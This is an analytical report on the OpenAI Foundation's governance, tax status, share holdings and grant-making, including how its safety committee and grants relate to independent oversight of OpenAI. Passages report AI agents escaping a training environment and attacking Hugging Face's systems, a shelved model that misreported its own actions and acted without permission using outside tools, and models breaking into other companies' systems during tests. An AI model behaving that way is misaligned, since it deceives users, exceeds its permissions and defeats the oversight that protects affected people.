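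Not For Private Gain said it was unrealistic to expect part-time directors to oversee a company with thousands of employees without full-time staff and expert advisers. The memorandum does not require the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly, although *OpenAI Report Card* claims it does. The closest provision requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the people and technology the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. The committee could presumably get help this way, but only from employees of the company it oversees.

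The committee is also part of the Foundation, which owns the shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the Foundation's warrant, which pays out only after a tenfold rise in the share price, might bias the committee towards releasing models quickly. The mission-only rule is meant to prevent this, but it works only if members follow it, and outsiders cannot watch them deliberate.

There is little public record of the committee's work. In July 2026, news broke that OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Report Card* says the California Attorney General's office is investigating. A September TechCrunch report, carried in translation by the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), said that the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a model and that Kolter had not commented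 publicly on the recent safety incidents.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, according to the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

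Zeff attributes the decision to the company, and a company employee explained it. There is no public evidence that the Safety and Security Committee ordered it. The committee may have advised the company or approved its decision in private, or the managers may have withdrawn the model before the committee needed to act. Outsiders can therefore learn little from the episode about whether the committee would overrule managers who wanted to go ahead.

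The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 does show that OpenAI will sometimes give up a product for safety reasons. The model was more capable than those already on sale, and its launch was only weeks away. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited the company for this and for recent decisions to pause development of other models over similar concerns. He still thought that a private company should not decide whether its potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

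Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI only a modest amount of money. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation, as Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Customers therefore had new products to buy until GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. An assistant that misleads its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, especially for a company already under investigation over runaway agents, so the cancellation may have served both safety and long-term revenue. Whether OpenAI would cancel a model that customers loved but that endangered other people would be a harder test of its commitment to safety.

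OpenAI's own staff found these faults, and the company could choose when to act on them and how to describe them. If the Foundation paid an outside laboratory to test the same model and publish the results, OpenAI would lose much of that control.

### Whether the rules reach grants

None of the attorneys general's specific safeguards covers the choice of grants, including a decision to fund or reject a study of OpenAI's models. The mission-only rule binds the company's board and the members of the Safety and Security Committee, and the power to halt releases applies to AI models and systems. The independence test and the audit committee are part of the company's governance. The 21-day notice requirement covers changes of control, mission, voting rights and location.

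California's memorandum places general duties on the Foundation's directors. They must further the mission, act with loyalty and care, and make sure the Foundation carries out its charitable purpose. A director who rejected a good grant in order to enrich OpenAI's investors would breach these duties. Tax law separately limits dealings with insiders. The memorandum also provides for "robust" conflict-of-interest policies across "the OpenAI enterprise", which presumably includes the Foundation, but it does not specify what they must contain and never mentions grants.

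If the hypothetical laboratory tested OpenAI's newest model and its results reached the company's board, the directors would have to judge the model's safety without considering stockholders' financial interests. No such ban applies when the Foundation decides whether to fund the test. A director could argue that protecting the value of the shares serves the mission. The duty of loyalty does not clearly rule this out, although a ban like the one for safety decisions would.

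The mission-only rule covers everything members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role, so it might apply to a grant if the committee chose it. But the committee's job is to oversee OpenAI's safety practices, and there is no sign that it chooses grants.

The company must supply the Foundation with staff and technology. The Foundation could use this duty to get access to models that a grantee wants to study, and the Foundation's board has the final say if the two organisations disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs. But the Foundation might also ask company employees to help assess grant proposals, including proposals to investigate the company's own products. The memorandum permits such help and sets no rule on when employees should recuse themselves.

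State officials could still ask about grants at their twice-yearly meetings with the Foundation's directors. The yearly public report that California requires covers the company's progress towards its mission, so it does not have to explain why the Foundation funded or refused a project.

### The people who choose the grants

*Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, March 2026) introduced the staff who would run the Foundation's programmes. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, became head of AI resilience. His programme includes AI model safety, where Taylor said the Foundation would support independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research. A request for a grant to test OpenAI's models would therefore naturally go to someone who helped build the company.

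Anna Makanju, who leads work on AI for charities and civil society, was previously OpenAI's vice president of global impact. Jacob Trefethen, the head of life sciences and curing diseases, came from outside OpenAI and had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Taylor named two senior administrators. Jeff Arnold, the director of operations, was an early member of OpenAI, and Robert Kaiden, the chief financial officer, had worked at Deloitte and Twitter.

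There are good reasons to hire people from OpenAI. Few outsiders know as much about how advanced models fail, and a co-founder may be able to get information or cooperation from the company that an outsider could not. But even if he owned no shares, Zaremba might find it harder than an outsider would to fund research that embarrasses former colleagues or casts doubt on decisions he took part in.

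The Foundation has not said publicly whether Zaremba, Makanju or Arnold owns OpenAI shares. Current and former employees own part of the company, so at least some of the three probably own shares, but this is an inference from their careers. It is also not public whether Trefethen or Kaiden received shares when they joined, or whether anyone sold or gave away shares on moving to the Foundation.

An employee who personally held OpenAI shares would have a more ordinary conflict of interest than the Foundation does, because the employee could keep the gains. If a damaging study cut the share price by 1%, an employee with $100 million in shares would lose $1 million, and no charitable purpose would offset that.

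Directors' holdings are unclear too. OpenAI's account of its ownership gives one combined figure for employees and investors and does not list directors' shares. Neither the OpenAI Foundation's announcement of Christiano's appointment nor his personal statement mentions whether he kept any financial interest from his years at the company.

The Foundation may not have a permanent chief to settle such questions. Its board was looking for an executive director in March, and its list of recent news includes the three new directors but no such appointment. Not For Private Gain had asked for a chief executive who was independent of the company and knew enough to help oversee its safety decisions, and had argued that Altman should be ineligible. Without an executive director, programme heads presumably answer to the board, nine of whose eleven directors also have duties to the company.

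The only specific recusal the Foundation has announced applies to Christiano's work for another organisation. He still advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced AI models, and will stand aside there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of competitors' models. The Foundation has published no similar rule requiring Zaremba, or directors who sit on both boards, to stand aside when a grant could affect OpenAI.

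## How shares become grants, and what the law requires

The Foundation needs cash to pay for research, but almost everything it owns is stock that does not trade on any exchange. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) describes the endowment as a single, illiquid stake, one that is hard to sell quickly at a fair price.

### Ways to raise the money

The most direct method is to sell shares to other investors, which large holders can do before OpenAI lists on a stock market. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital was selling part of its stake in August 2026, according to *Thrive Capital's first investor letter shows how completely OpenAI has come to define it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

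At the November valuation of $1.25 trillion, $1 billion of stock is 0.08% of OpenAI. If the Foundation owns about 22%, it could sell that much and still own 21.9%. Raising the full $25 billion it has pledged would reduce its stake to about 20%, if the shares sold at that valuation. The Foundation would keep its power to appoint directors, which comes from its separate Class N shares, but it would be slightly easier for other shareholders to gather the two-thirds vote needed to remove a director.

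Contracts often restrict sales of a private company's shares, for example by requiring the holder to get the company's consent or to offer the shares to existing investors first. It is not publicly known whether the Foundation's ordinary shares carry such restrictions. Thrive was evidently able to sell shares, but its terms may differ from the Foundation's. California's memorandum protects the Class N shares, but a sale of ordinary shares is not among the four events that require 21 days' notice to the state.

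OpenAI could instead pay a dividend, a cash payment to all shareholders in proportion to their holdings. For the Foundation to receive $1 billion, OpenAI would have to pay out about $4.5 billion in total. OpenAI is losing money and raising more from investors, so it is unlikely to do that soon.

The Foundation could also borrow against its shares. It would keep the shares but owe interest. If the share price fell sharply, the lender might demand early repayment or take the stock, so the debt would give the Foundation another reason to fear bad news about OpenAI.

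Finally, the Foundation could give shares directly to grantees and let them decide when to sell. This would suit a large university better than a small charity that has salaries to pay. It would also pass the conflict of interest on to grantees, since a laboratory that held OpenAI stock would lose money if its tests of OpenAI's models drove the price down.

### The possible stock market listing

On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed listing papers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. A confidential filing lets SEC staff review a draft before the public sees it. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "not decided on timing yet" and that "it may be a while", because some of its plans would probably be easier as a private company. OpenAI was still trying to finish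 a private fundraising round in December, which fits that statement.

A listing would give the Foundation's shares a public price and many more buyers, but the Foundation could not sell them all at once. Existing owners usually promise the banks that run a listing not to sell for about six months. After that, the SEC's Rule 144 generally limits a controlling shareholder's open-market sales in any three months to 1% of the shares in that class or the average weekly trading volume, whichever is greater. For a company worth $1.25 trillion with a single main class of shares, 1% is $12.5 billion, so the rule would hardly slow a foundation that wanted to spend $1 billion a year.

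Laws against insider trading could cause more difficulty. The directors who sit on both boards learn confidential information about the company, and the Foundation could not lawfully sell shares on the basis of important bad news that the public had not heard, such as a serious flaw in a forthcoming model. Large shareholders often deal with this by scheduling sales in advance, when they have no such information.

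A listing would also reveal much about the stake, because companies that go public must disclose their share classes, main owners and dealings with insiders. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the Associated Press that with a public company, "people are checking your balance sheet".

A less hopeful commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that maximising shareholders' returns would inevitably conflict with the Foundation's charitable duties, and that ordinary investors would suffer when the conflict reached a court. It called for the SEC to make sure that investors understood the risk. OpenAI already has private shareholders, so a listing would not create this conflict, but it would expose far more people to it.

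### Where the cash has come from

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If it paid all of those awards by the end of the year, it must have received at least about $27 million during the year.

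The sums in 2026 are much larger. According to 金融界, by early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. Its old savings could not have covered this. It may have sold shares, borrowed, or received money from the company, but public reports do not identify the source.

If the Foundation sold shares to raise cash for grants, it now depends slightly less on OpenAI. If OpenAI instead supplies the cash each year, the Foundation's grant budget depends on the company's managers as well as its share price.

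### Why the Foundation counts as a public charity

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation. US tax law treats a charity as a private foundation unless it qualifies for an exception, and the most common exception is for charities with broad public support. The rationale is that a charity funded by a single fortune lacks the outside scrutiny that comes with having to keep attracting donations.

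OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 sets out the calculation. A charity passes if at least a third of its support over five years comes from the general public or government. "Support" means donations plus investment income such as interest and dividends. Any one donor's gifts count as public only up to 2% of total support, unless the donor is a government body or a publicly supported charity. A charity with at least 10% but less than a third can still qualify if other facts show it is publicly supported.

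From 2020 to 2024, the nonprofit received $7.7 million in donations, all of which counted as public, and $1.2 million in investment income. Public support was therefore 86.75% of the total, so the nonprofit easily passed the public support test. But the donations were small, equal to less than 0.005% of the $167 billion it reported owning a year later.

The calculation includes dividends from the stake but not the stake's size. It also leaves out gains from selling shares, because the form excludes gains on capital assets. Whether the Foundation raises cash through dividends or share sales could therefore change its legal status. The table shows how an extra $100 million would have affected the 2020–2024 result.

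| Source of the extra $100 million | Total support | Public support | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of shares | $8.9 million | $7.7 million | 86.75% |
| Dividend from OpenAI Group | $108.9 million | $7.7 million | 7.1% |
| Gift from OpenAI Group | $108.9 million | $9.9 million | 9.1% |

Either the dividend or the gift would have pushed the nonprofit below even the 10% minimum. A charity that passes the test in one year keeps its status for the next, so the 2024 result also covers 2025. From 2026, large payments from the company could make the Foundation a private foundation, unless it also attracted many more donations or qualified another way. The Foundation therefore has a strong tax reason to sell shares rather than take such payments.

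Ellen Aprill, a senior scholar at UCLA's law school, concludes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the nonprofit still qualifies as a public charity. After the recapitalisation, some commentators speculated that it had already become a private foundation. Aprill also examines what would follow if it were reclassified as one.

### What would change for a private foundation

Congress wrote the main rules for private foundations in 1969, partly because wealthy families were using foundations to keep control of companies while giving little to charity.

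Section 4942 of the Internal Revenue Code requires a private foundation to spend about 5% of the value of its investments on its charitable purposes each year. The foundation has until the end of the following year to spend each year's amount, and reasonable administrative costs count. If it falls short, it owes a tax of 30% of the shortfall, and 100% if it still does not spend the money.

Section 4943 limits how much of a business a foundation can own. The limit is usually 20% of the voting stock, minus whatever the foundation's insiders, such as directors and major donors, hold. It rises to 35% if outsiders have effective control of the business. An Internal Revenue Service explanation reproduced by Longterm Wiki defines effective control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, "whether or not actually exercised". The OpenAI Foundation has that power itself, so it could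 not use the 35% limit.

The Foundation held 26% in October 2025 and now holds an estimated 22%, both above the 20% limit. These percentages probably understate the problem, because tax regulations normally measure voting stock by its power to elect directors, and the Foundation's Class N shares let it appoint all of OpenAI Group's directors. On that measure, the Foundation might hold nearly 100% of the votes. In that case, selling a few ordinary shares would not be enough to comply, and the Foundation would probably have to give up control.

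In 2018, Congress added an exception that let the charity that owns the food company Newman's Own keep the whole business. To qualify, a foundation must own all the voting stock, the business must give all its profits to charity, and most of the foundation's directors must not be directors or officers of the business. OpenAI would fail at least the last two conditions, because other investors own most of the company and the two boards overlap heavily.

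The Foundation's lawyers could reply that OpenAI Group is a way of carrying out the mission, not an investment. Both the spending rule and the ownership limit make exceptions for assets or businesses that directly serve a charity's purpose. The 2024 tax return already describes the company this way, listing early testing of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and free access to the o1-mini model among the nonprofit's accomplishments. The argument would still be difficult to make for a company with $50 billion in annualised revenue and outside shareholders who expect a profit.

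Section 4941 bans most financial dealings between a private foundation and its insiders, even on fair terms. The Foundation could not sell shares to one of its own directors at any price. It could still accept free staff and technology from the company, because the ban does not cover free services.

These rules would make the Foundation spend faster and could break its link with OpenAI, but they would not determine which research it funds. In one respect, they would make independent oversight harder to fund, because a private foundation faces heavy taxes on money it spends on lobbying, whereas public charities may do some. Under the standard limits included in the 2024 return, a charity that spends more than $17 million a year can spend up to $1 million of that on lobbying. The Foundation can therefore pay directly for a small campaign for stricter AI laws.

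### The rules that apply anyway

Public charities must also serve the public rather than private interests. Section 501(c)(3), which grants the tax exemption, forbids a charity to pass its earnings to insiders and requires that any benefit to private parties be incidental to its charitable work. If the Foundation paid for job training whose main effect was to sell ChatGPT subscriptions, it could break the rule on private benefit, because other investors own most of OpenAI and would take most of the profit. The rule is much less useful against a decision to reject a grant, because the Foundation pays out nothing and it would be very hard to prove that the refusal benefited OpenAI's investors.

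Section 4958 penalises "excess benefit transactions", in which an insider gets more from a charity than the charity gets in return. Suppose the Foundation sold a director shares worth $10 million for $6 million. The director would have to repay the $4 million difference with interest and pay a tax of 25% of that difference, or $1 million. A director who failed to repay in time would owe another 200%, or $8 million. Managers who knowingly approved the sale could also owe a tax. Section 4958 would allow the sale at a fair price, unlike the stricter rule for private foundations. OpenAI reported on its 2024 return that it had not taken part in any excess benefit transaction.

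State law also requires charities to invest prudently. California and Delaware have both adopted versions of the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, a model law on charities' investments. It requires a charity to diversify its investments unless the charity reasonably decides that, because of special circumstances, not diversifying would better serve its purposes. A charity with almost all its wealth in one unprofitable company would normally need strong reasons for not diversifying.

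The Foundation can argue that its shares are exempt, because the act does not cover assets that a charity holds mainly to carry out its purpose. This exemption clearly fits the Class N shares, which exist to give the Foundation control. The argument is weaker for the ordinary shares, because Taylor presents their growing value as the source of money for philanthropy. The attorneys general could challenge this argument, but they have not publicly required the Foundation to sell anything.

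### How quickly the Foundation is spending

The spending rule for private foundations is a useful benchmark, though it does not bind the Foundation. The table uses the $167 billion figure from the 2025 tax filing, which includes the value of the rights to more shares.

| Spending | Amount | Share of $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Grants awarded in 2025 | $41 million | 0.02% |
| Grants planned for a year from March 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% |
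| A 5% payout | $8.35 billion | 5% |
| The whole pledge | $25 billion | 15% |

The pledge has no published timetable, as Beaty (2026) noted in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs…*. Fulfilling it would take 25 years at $1 billion a year, or three years at $8.35 billion a year.

Judging the Foundation by 2025 would be unfair, because it held the shares for only about two months of that year. The rule for private foundations counts only the days on which a foundation owned an asset. For the 65 days from 28 October, and leaving aside the profit rights that the shares replaced, the rule would have required the Foundation to spend about $1.5 billion by the end of 2026. The Foundation has approved $1 billion and paid several hundred million dollars, so it is below that standard, but by much less than it appears from the 2025 percentage. For 2026, a full year at higher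 valuations, the rule would require well over $8.35 billion.

The Foundation has good reasons not to spend that much yet. Its 2024 return listed one employee, and Inside Philanthropy reported in June 2026 that it was still hiring staff. The nonprofit's spending had fallen from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary, so it had little grant-making experience. A new team that had to give away $8 billion in a year might waste a lot of it.

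Waiting to sell has also been profitable so far. By the estimates given earlier, ordinary shares worth $8.35 billion at the end of 2025 would have been worth about $16 billion by November 2026. A foundation that sold them at the end of 2025 to meet a deadline would have given up nearly half their November 2026 value.

Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, a California grant-maker, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the first $40.5 million round was "an embarrassingly small amount of money" given OpenAI's resources. The gain from waiting was also partly luck, since holding so much in one stock could have halved the money instead. Some of the work may be worth much more if it happens soon, because research on making AI safe loses much of its value if it comes too late.

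A forced sale at a low price is a real risk, but one that is easy to exaggerate. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, nearly 15 times the amount of a 5% payout. However, those investors were putting money into the company, and might have been less eager to buy shares from the charity that controls it. They might even have read a large sale as a sign that insiders had lost confidence.

Selling could also make it harder for the company to raise money. When OpenAI is selling new shares, as it was in December, any shares the Foundation sells compete with them. Most of the people who would decide whether the Foundation sells are also responsible for the company's finances. They could have sound charitable reasons for waiting, but waiting also benefits the company.

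## What the Foundation has pledged and funded

The sums the OpenAI Foundation has announced are at different stages. A pledge is a promise of a total, usually without named recipients. An approved grant commits money to a particular recipient, who may receive it in instalments over several years. To judge a grant, outsiders also need to know its recipient, amount and conditions.

The largest sum is a $25 billion pledge for disease research and AI resilience, and the Foundation has not announced how it will divide the money between them. In March 2026, Taylor, the chair of the board, said the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across those two programmes, jobs and community grants. The two sums overlap, because that year's spending on disease research and AI resilience counts towards both.

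The Foundation approved that $1 billion in the eight months to early December but had paid only several hundred million dollars of it, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The Foundation kept its promise more than three months early if by "invest" Taylor meant approving grants, but it has until March 2027 to pay the rest if he meant paying them.

Either way, the Foundation has grown quickly for an organisation that had almost stopped making grants after 2019, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. OpenAI's tax return for 2024 reports $7.6 million in grants, less than 1% of what the Foundation approved in those eight months of 2026.

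### Community grants and the Nonprofit Commission

The Foundation's first grants after the recapitalisation went to community groups. They grew out of the work of the Nonprofit Commission, a group of outside advisers that OpenAI set up in 2025 while negotiating its restructuring. The commission, whose members included the labour leader Dolores Huerta, urged OpenAI to consult communities widely, according to Beaty's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). OpenAI responded in July 2025 by promising $50 million, the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) reported.

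That money became the first People-First AI Fund. After an open call, the Foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 groups in December 2025 and the remaining $9.5 million in June 2026, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The December grants averaged about $195,000 and supported work such as technology training for young people, mental health care for veterans and AI literacy. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) called the December grants OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment up to then.

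The second fund gave $50 million to 163 groups in October 2026, an average of about $307,000 each. It prioritized community support services, arts and culture, and local journalism. One recipient, JustFix in New York, is exploring AI tools that help renters understand their rent records and deal with eviction. Another, the Nashville Jazz Workshop, plans to make its concert archive searchable.

*Not For Private Gain* raised the concern that the Foundation might favour schemes that teach people to use ChatGPT. The terms of the second fund are evidence against this. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), the grants are unrestricted, and recipients may choose any company's AI tools or none.

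The fund still looks for groups interested in using AI, and OpenAI may gain a little when more organisations use it. But a few hundred small charities add little to the sales of a company whose chatbot has a billion users. A separate programme under Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president, could benefit the company more. Inside Philanthropy describes it as focused less on making grants than on bringing AI tools and training to nonprofits. If those tools were mainly OpenAI's, the programme would also find customers for the company.

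### Disease research

The life sciences programme began in April 2026 with about $100 million in grants, mainly for research on Alzheimer's disease. Taylor had said a month earlier that researchers would aim to use AI to map how the disease develops, find biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) for use in clinics and trials, and match treatments to patients. Some of those treatments might be drugs already approved for other conditions.

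In September, the Foundation added more than $125 million for scientific datasets that any researcher can use. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, explain the reasoning. AI can now make discoveries in parts of mathematics without new observations, but they expect many remaining breakthroughs in medicine to need more data. Some valuable datasets never appear because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. They name three of the projects:

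- OpenADMET will build datasets and run blinded competitions to test how well AI models predict the way a drug is absorbed and moves around the body. Poor predictions are one reason why about 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials.
- CTD Commons will try to obtain and publish the regulatory files of abandoned drugs. These contain animal safety results, manufacturing details and letters to and from the US drug regulator, most of which never reach a scientific journal.
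- The University of North Carolina (UNC) will measure which targets appear on the surface of tumour cells and how strongly patients' immune systems react to them. Designers of personalised cancer vaccines now have to infer much of this from genetic sequences.

UNC's cancer centre received $40 million, according to ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026). That money probably comes out of the $125 million, in which case one university got almost a third of the total.

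OpenAI could train its models on the new data, but so could its competitors. The public benefit is much clearer than any advantage to the company, and these grants would be good charity no matter who paid for them.

### Jobs and city services

By June 2026, the Foundation had committed an initial $250 million to a programme on jobs and the economy, almost twice what it had announced for AI resilience. Taylor said the Foundation had begun by consulting unions, small business owners, economists and others about practical solutions.

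It is unclear whether this money counts towards the $25 billion. Zaremba, who runs the AI resilience programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that AI's economic effects belong to the "broader AI resilience agenda" but that the Foundation was handling them separately because of their scale. On a generous reading, spending on jobs would count towards the pledge, but Taylor's list in March treated jobs and AI resilience as different programmes.

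In October, the OpenAI Foundation and the Rockefeller Foundation announced a $50 million partnership to help cities improve public services with AI. They invited cities around the world to propose uses of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, in fields such as public health and economic mobility. OpenAI is one of the few companies that make such models, so the programme could bring it customers even if every city chose its supplier freely.

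### What AI resilience means

Zaremba describes AI resilience as everything a society needs to limit the risks of AI and enjoy its benefits. He compares it with fire safety. Cities became safer through hydrants, fire-resistant materials, professional fire brigades and building codes, which took a very long time to develop. Electricity became safe within decades, through better wiring, circuit breakers, common standards and independent testing bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories. He thinks society has only years to develop similar protections for AI.

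He also writes in his essay that the early OpenAI team thought making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment. He still considers alignment critical, but now sees it as one part of a larger task that includes independent research, public infrastructure and coordination between companies.

Zaremba's comparison with Underwriters Laboratories is less favorable to the Foundation than he may have intended. The insurers who backed the laboratory in its early years gained from strict tests, because they lost money when faulty wiring burned buildings down. The Foundation could lose money from strict tests of OpenAI's models, at least in the short run.

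Taylor's description of the programme has widened. Announcing the pledge in October 2025, he spoke of "technical solutions" and drew a parallel with the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet. Read narrowly, that would cover software that blocks attacks, but perhaps not a laboratory that publishes unwelcome reports about ChatGPT. In March 2026, he wrote that model safety would include independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research. Under this wording, the hypothetical laboratory that wants to test OpenAI's newest model would clearly be eligible.

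In June, Zaremba went somewhat further and called for independent institutions to evaluate models and public infrastructure to verify that companies deploy them safely. He said the world needs these things but did not promise to fund any particular one. The older phrase, "practical technical solutions", remains on the OpenAI Foundation's homepage.

The programme has four areas. Taylor listed three of them in March, and Zaremba's essay added cybersecurity.

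Bio-resilience aims to prevent engineered pandemics. Zaremba prioritises defences that work against any pathogen, since nobody can know in advance what an attacker would design. These include early detection of outbreaks, protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and medical treatments. He also wants to make it harder for malicious people to get the expertise, equipment and materials they would need.

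Cyber-resilience focuses on organisations that matter to society but cannot afford a large company's defences. It also covers preparation for new security problems that artificial general intelligence might bring.

AI model safety covers how the models themselves behave, including whether they tell the truth and stay under human control. Zaremba writes that models could "break out", deceive people or pursue goals nobody gave them. This area is the closest to independent oversight of OpenAI, because researchers cannot study how advanced models fail without studying the companies that make them. According to Inside Philanthropy, Zaremba has publicly urged rival laboratories to test one another's models.

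The Foundation's work on young people starts with research into how AI affects their learning, development and relationships. Zaremba wants the results to shape safety standards and design principles for "any AI product", which would include ChatGPT. If the research finds that a feature harms teenagers, OpenAI could have to change it.

### Who has received AI resilience money

In June, Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was "working to finalize" more than $130 million in AI resilience grants and would share them publicly soon. He named no recipients. On 1 October, the programme's entry on the Foundation's website still linked only to his essay, and a search in early December found no list of grantees, though one may exist.

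One recipient, the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio, has identified itself, announcing a $17.2 million grant from the Foundation in *Building a three day early warning*. SecureBio does not say which programme the money comes from, but the project closely matches Zaremba's description of bio-resilience. If the grant is part of the $130 million, it makes up about 13% of that total.

SecureBio looks for new pathogens by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. A conventional test can find only the viruses it was designed to detect, and an attacker could design one that no existing test would detect. Sequencing everything in a sample avoids this problem but is slow. The grant should cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three. It will also pay for more sequencing, swab collection in three more cities, and attempts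 by SecureBio and outside consultants to find gaps an attacker could exploit.

The grant's conditions matter more than usual because another team at SecureBio tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks, sometimes before their release. SecureBio says that it may spend the grant only on detection, and that the grant does not limit what any part of the organisation can research, publish or say. The testing team has its own leadership, budget and deliverables. SecureBio also told the Foundation that the money would not influence what it says about OpenAI's models, and reports that the Foundation fully agreed.

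These are good terms, and the announcement mentions that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently broken into other companies' systems during security tests. The separation has limits, though. SecureBio writes that a system able to protect a whole country would need much more money, so it will be looking for large funders again, and the Foundation is an obvious one to ask. The grant also doesn't fund SecureBio's testing of AI models, including OpenAI's, which is left to other funders.

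The Foundation may have paid for safety research elsewhere. According to OpenAI's 2024 tax return, the nonprofit had supported other charities working on AI research and safety since its founding.

### How much of the money outsiders can trace

The table gives the latest known stage of each commitment.

| Commitment | Amount | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Disease research and AI resilience | $25 billion | Pledged, with no timetable |
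| First People-First AI Fund | $50 million | Awarded, December 2025 and June 2026 |
| Second People-First AI Fund | $50 million | Awarded, October 2026 |
| Alzheimer's research | about $100 million | Grants announced, April 2026 |
| Public health data | more than $125 million | First grants announced, September 2026 |
| Jobs and the economy | $250 million | Committed, June 2026 |
| AI resilience | more than $130 million | Near approval, June 2026 |
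| City services, with Rockefeller | $50 million between them | Open to proposals, October 2026 |

Excluding the $25 billion pledge and the 2025 grants, these commitments total about $665 million to $715 million, depending on how much of the city programme Rockefeller pays for. The Foundation had approved $1 billion by early December. Even if that total includes every commitment in the table since April, roughly $300 million went to purposes not identified in these announcements. Some of it may be further AI resilience grants, which Zaremba had said were coming.

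At least two large grants, UNC's $40 million and SecureBio's $17.2 million, have a known recipient, amount and purpose. Together they make up about 6% of the approved total. The Foundation also publishes the names of all 163 groups that received the second community fund's $50 million.

### Which grants could cost OpenAI money

Independent oversight can produce conclusions that are unwelcome to OpenAI. A simple way to identify grants that fund it is to ask whether the work could lead to a finding or a rule that costs OpenAI money. For example, a test could produce damaging results about a model, or a study could persuade legislators to restrict how companies sell chatbots to children.

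Almost any research could hurt OpenAI through a long enough chain of events, so the table covers only what each project is likely to produce if it goes well. For example, SecureBio's sequencing might one day detect a virus that somebody designed with ChatGPT, and the news would badly hurt OpenAI. But the attack would cause that harm, and early detection would probably reduce it.

| Work | Money | Could it cost OpenAI money? | Reason |
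|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing of AI models | Unknown part of the AI resilience grants | Yes | Testers could publish serious faults in OpenAI's products |
| AI's effects on young people | Unknown part of the AI resilience grants | Yes | Evidence of harm could lead to age limits or forced redesigns |
| Cyber-resilience | Unknown part of the AI resilience grants | Doubtful | Protecting hospitals costs OpenAI nothing, but studying AI attacks might implicate its models |
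| Jobs and the economy | $250 million | Doubtful | Research on job losses could support new taxes, whereas retraining would not |
| Local journalism | Unknown part of the second community fund | Doubtful | Newsrooms may investigate OpenAI, but the fund is meant to help them explore AI |
| SecureBio's pathogen detection | $17.2 million | No | It looks for viruses and does not test models |
| Alzheimer's research | about $100 million | No | It studies a disease |
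| Public health data, including UNC | more than $125 million | No | It may make AI more useful in medicine |
| City services | $50 million, shared | No | It is more likely to bring OpenAI customers |
| Other community grants | Most of $100 million | No | They support local services and culture |

The two clear cases are descriptions of what the Foundation intends to support, with no known grantee or amount. None of the named grants above is a clear case.

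A grant marked "no" can still be worthwhile, since most good charity has nothing to do with testing OpenAI. The Foundation did not avoid a difficult question by giving $40 million to cancer research. The pattern also has an innocent explanation, which is that a cancer centre with laboratories and staff can take a large grant almost at once, while few organisations can test advanced models well. The Foundation may need to help build new ones. The unnamed recipients of the $130 million could also include several testers of OpenAI's models, which would greatly change the first row of the table.

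### Work the Foundation has not announced

The Foundation does not mention a lawsuit against an AI company in any of its grant descriptions. Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance, which received money from the second community fund, gives free legal help to people facing poverty, housing problems or disability. The Foundation describes the group's project as a trial of AI tools for taking on clients and producing material in several languages.

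The announcements also include no campaigns for binding regulation. Taylor wrote about industry standards, which companies usually adopt voluntarily, and Zaremba wrote about research that would help policymakers decide. But Zaremba also praised building codes, which governments enforce by law, so his examples don't rule out regulation. Tax law would also let the Foundation fund work on regulation, since policy research need not count towards its lobbying limit.

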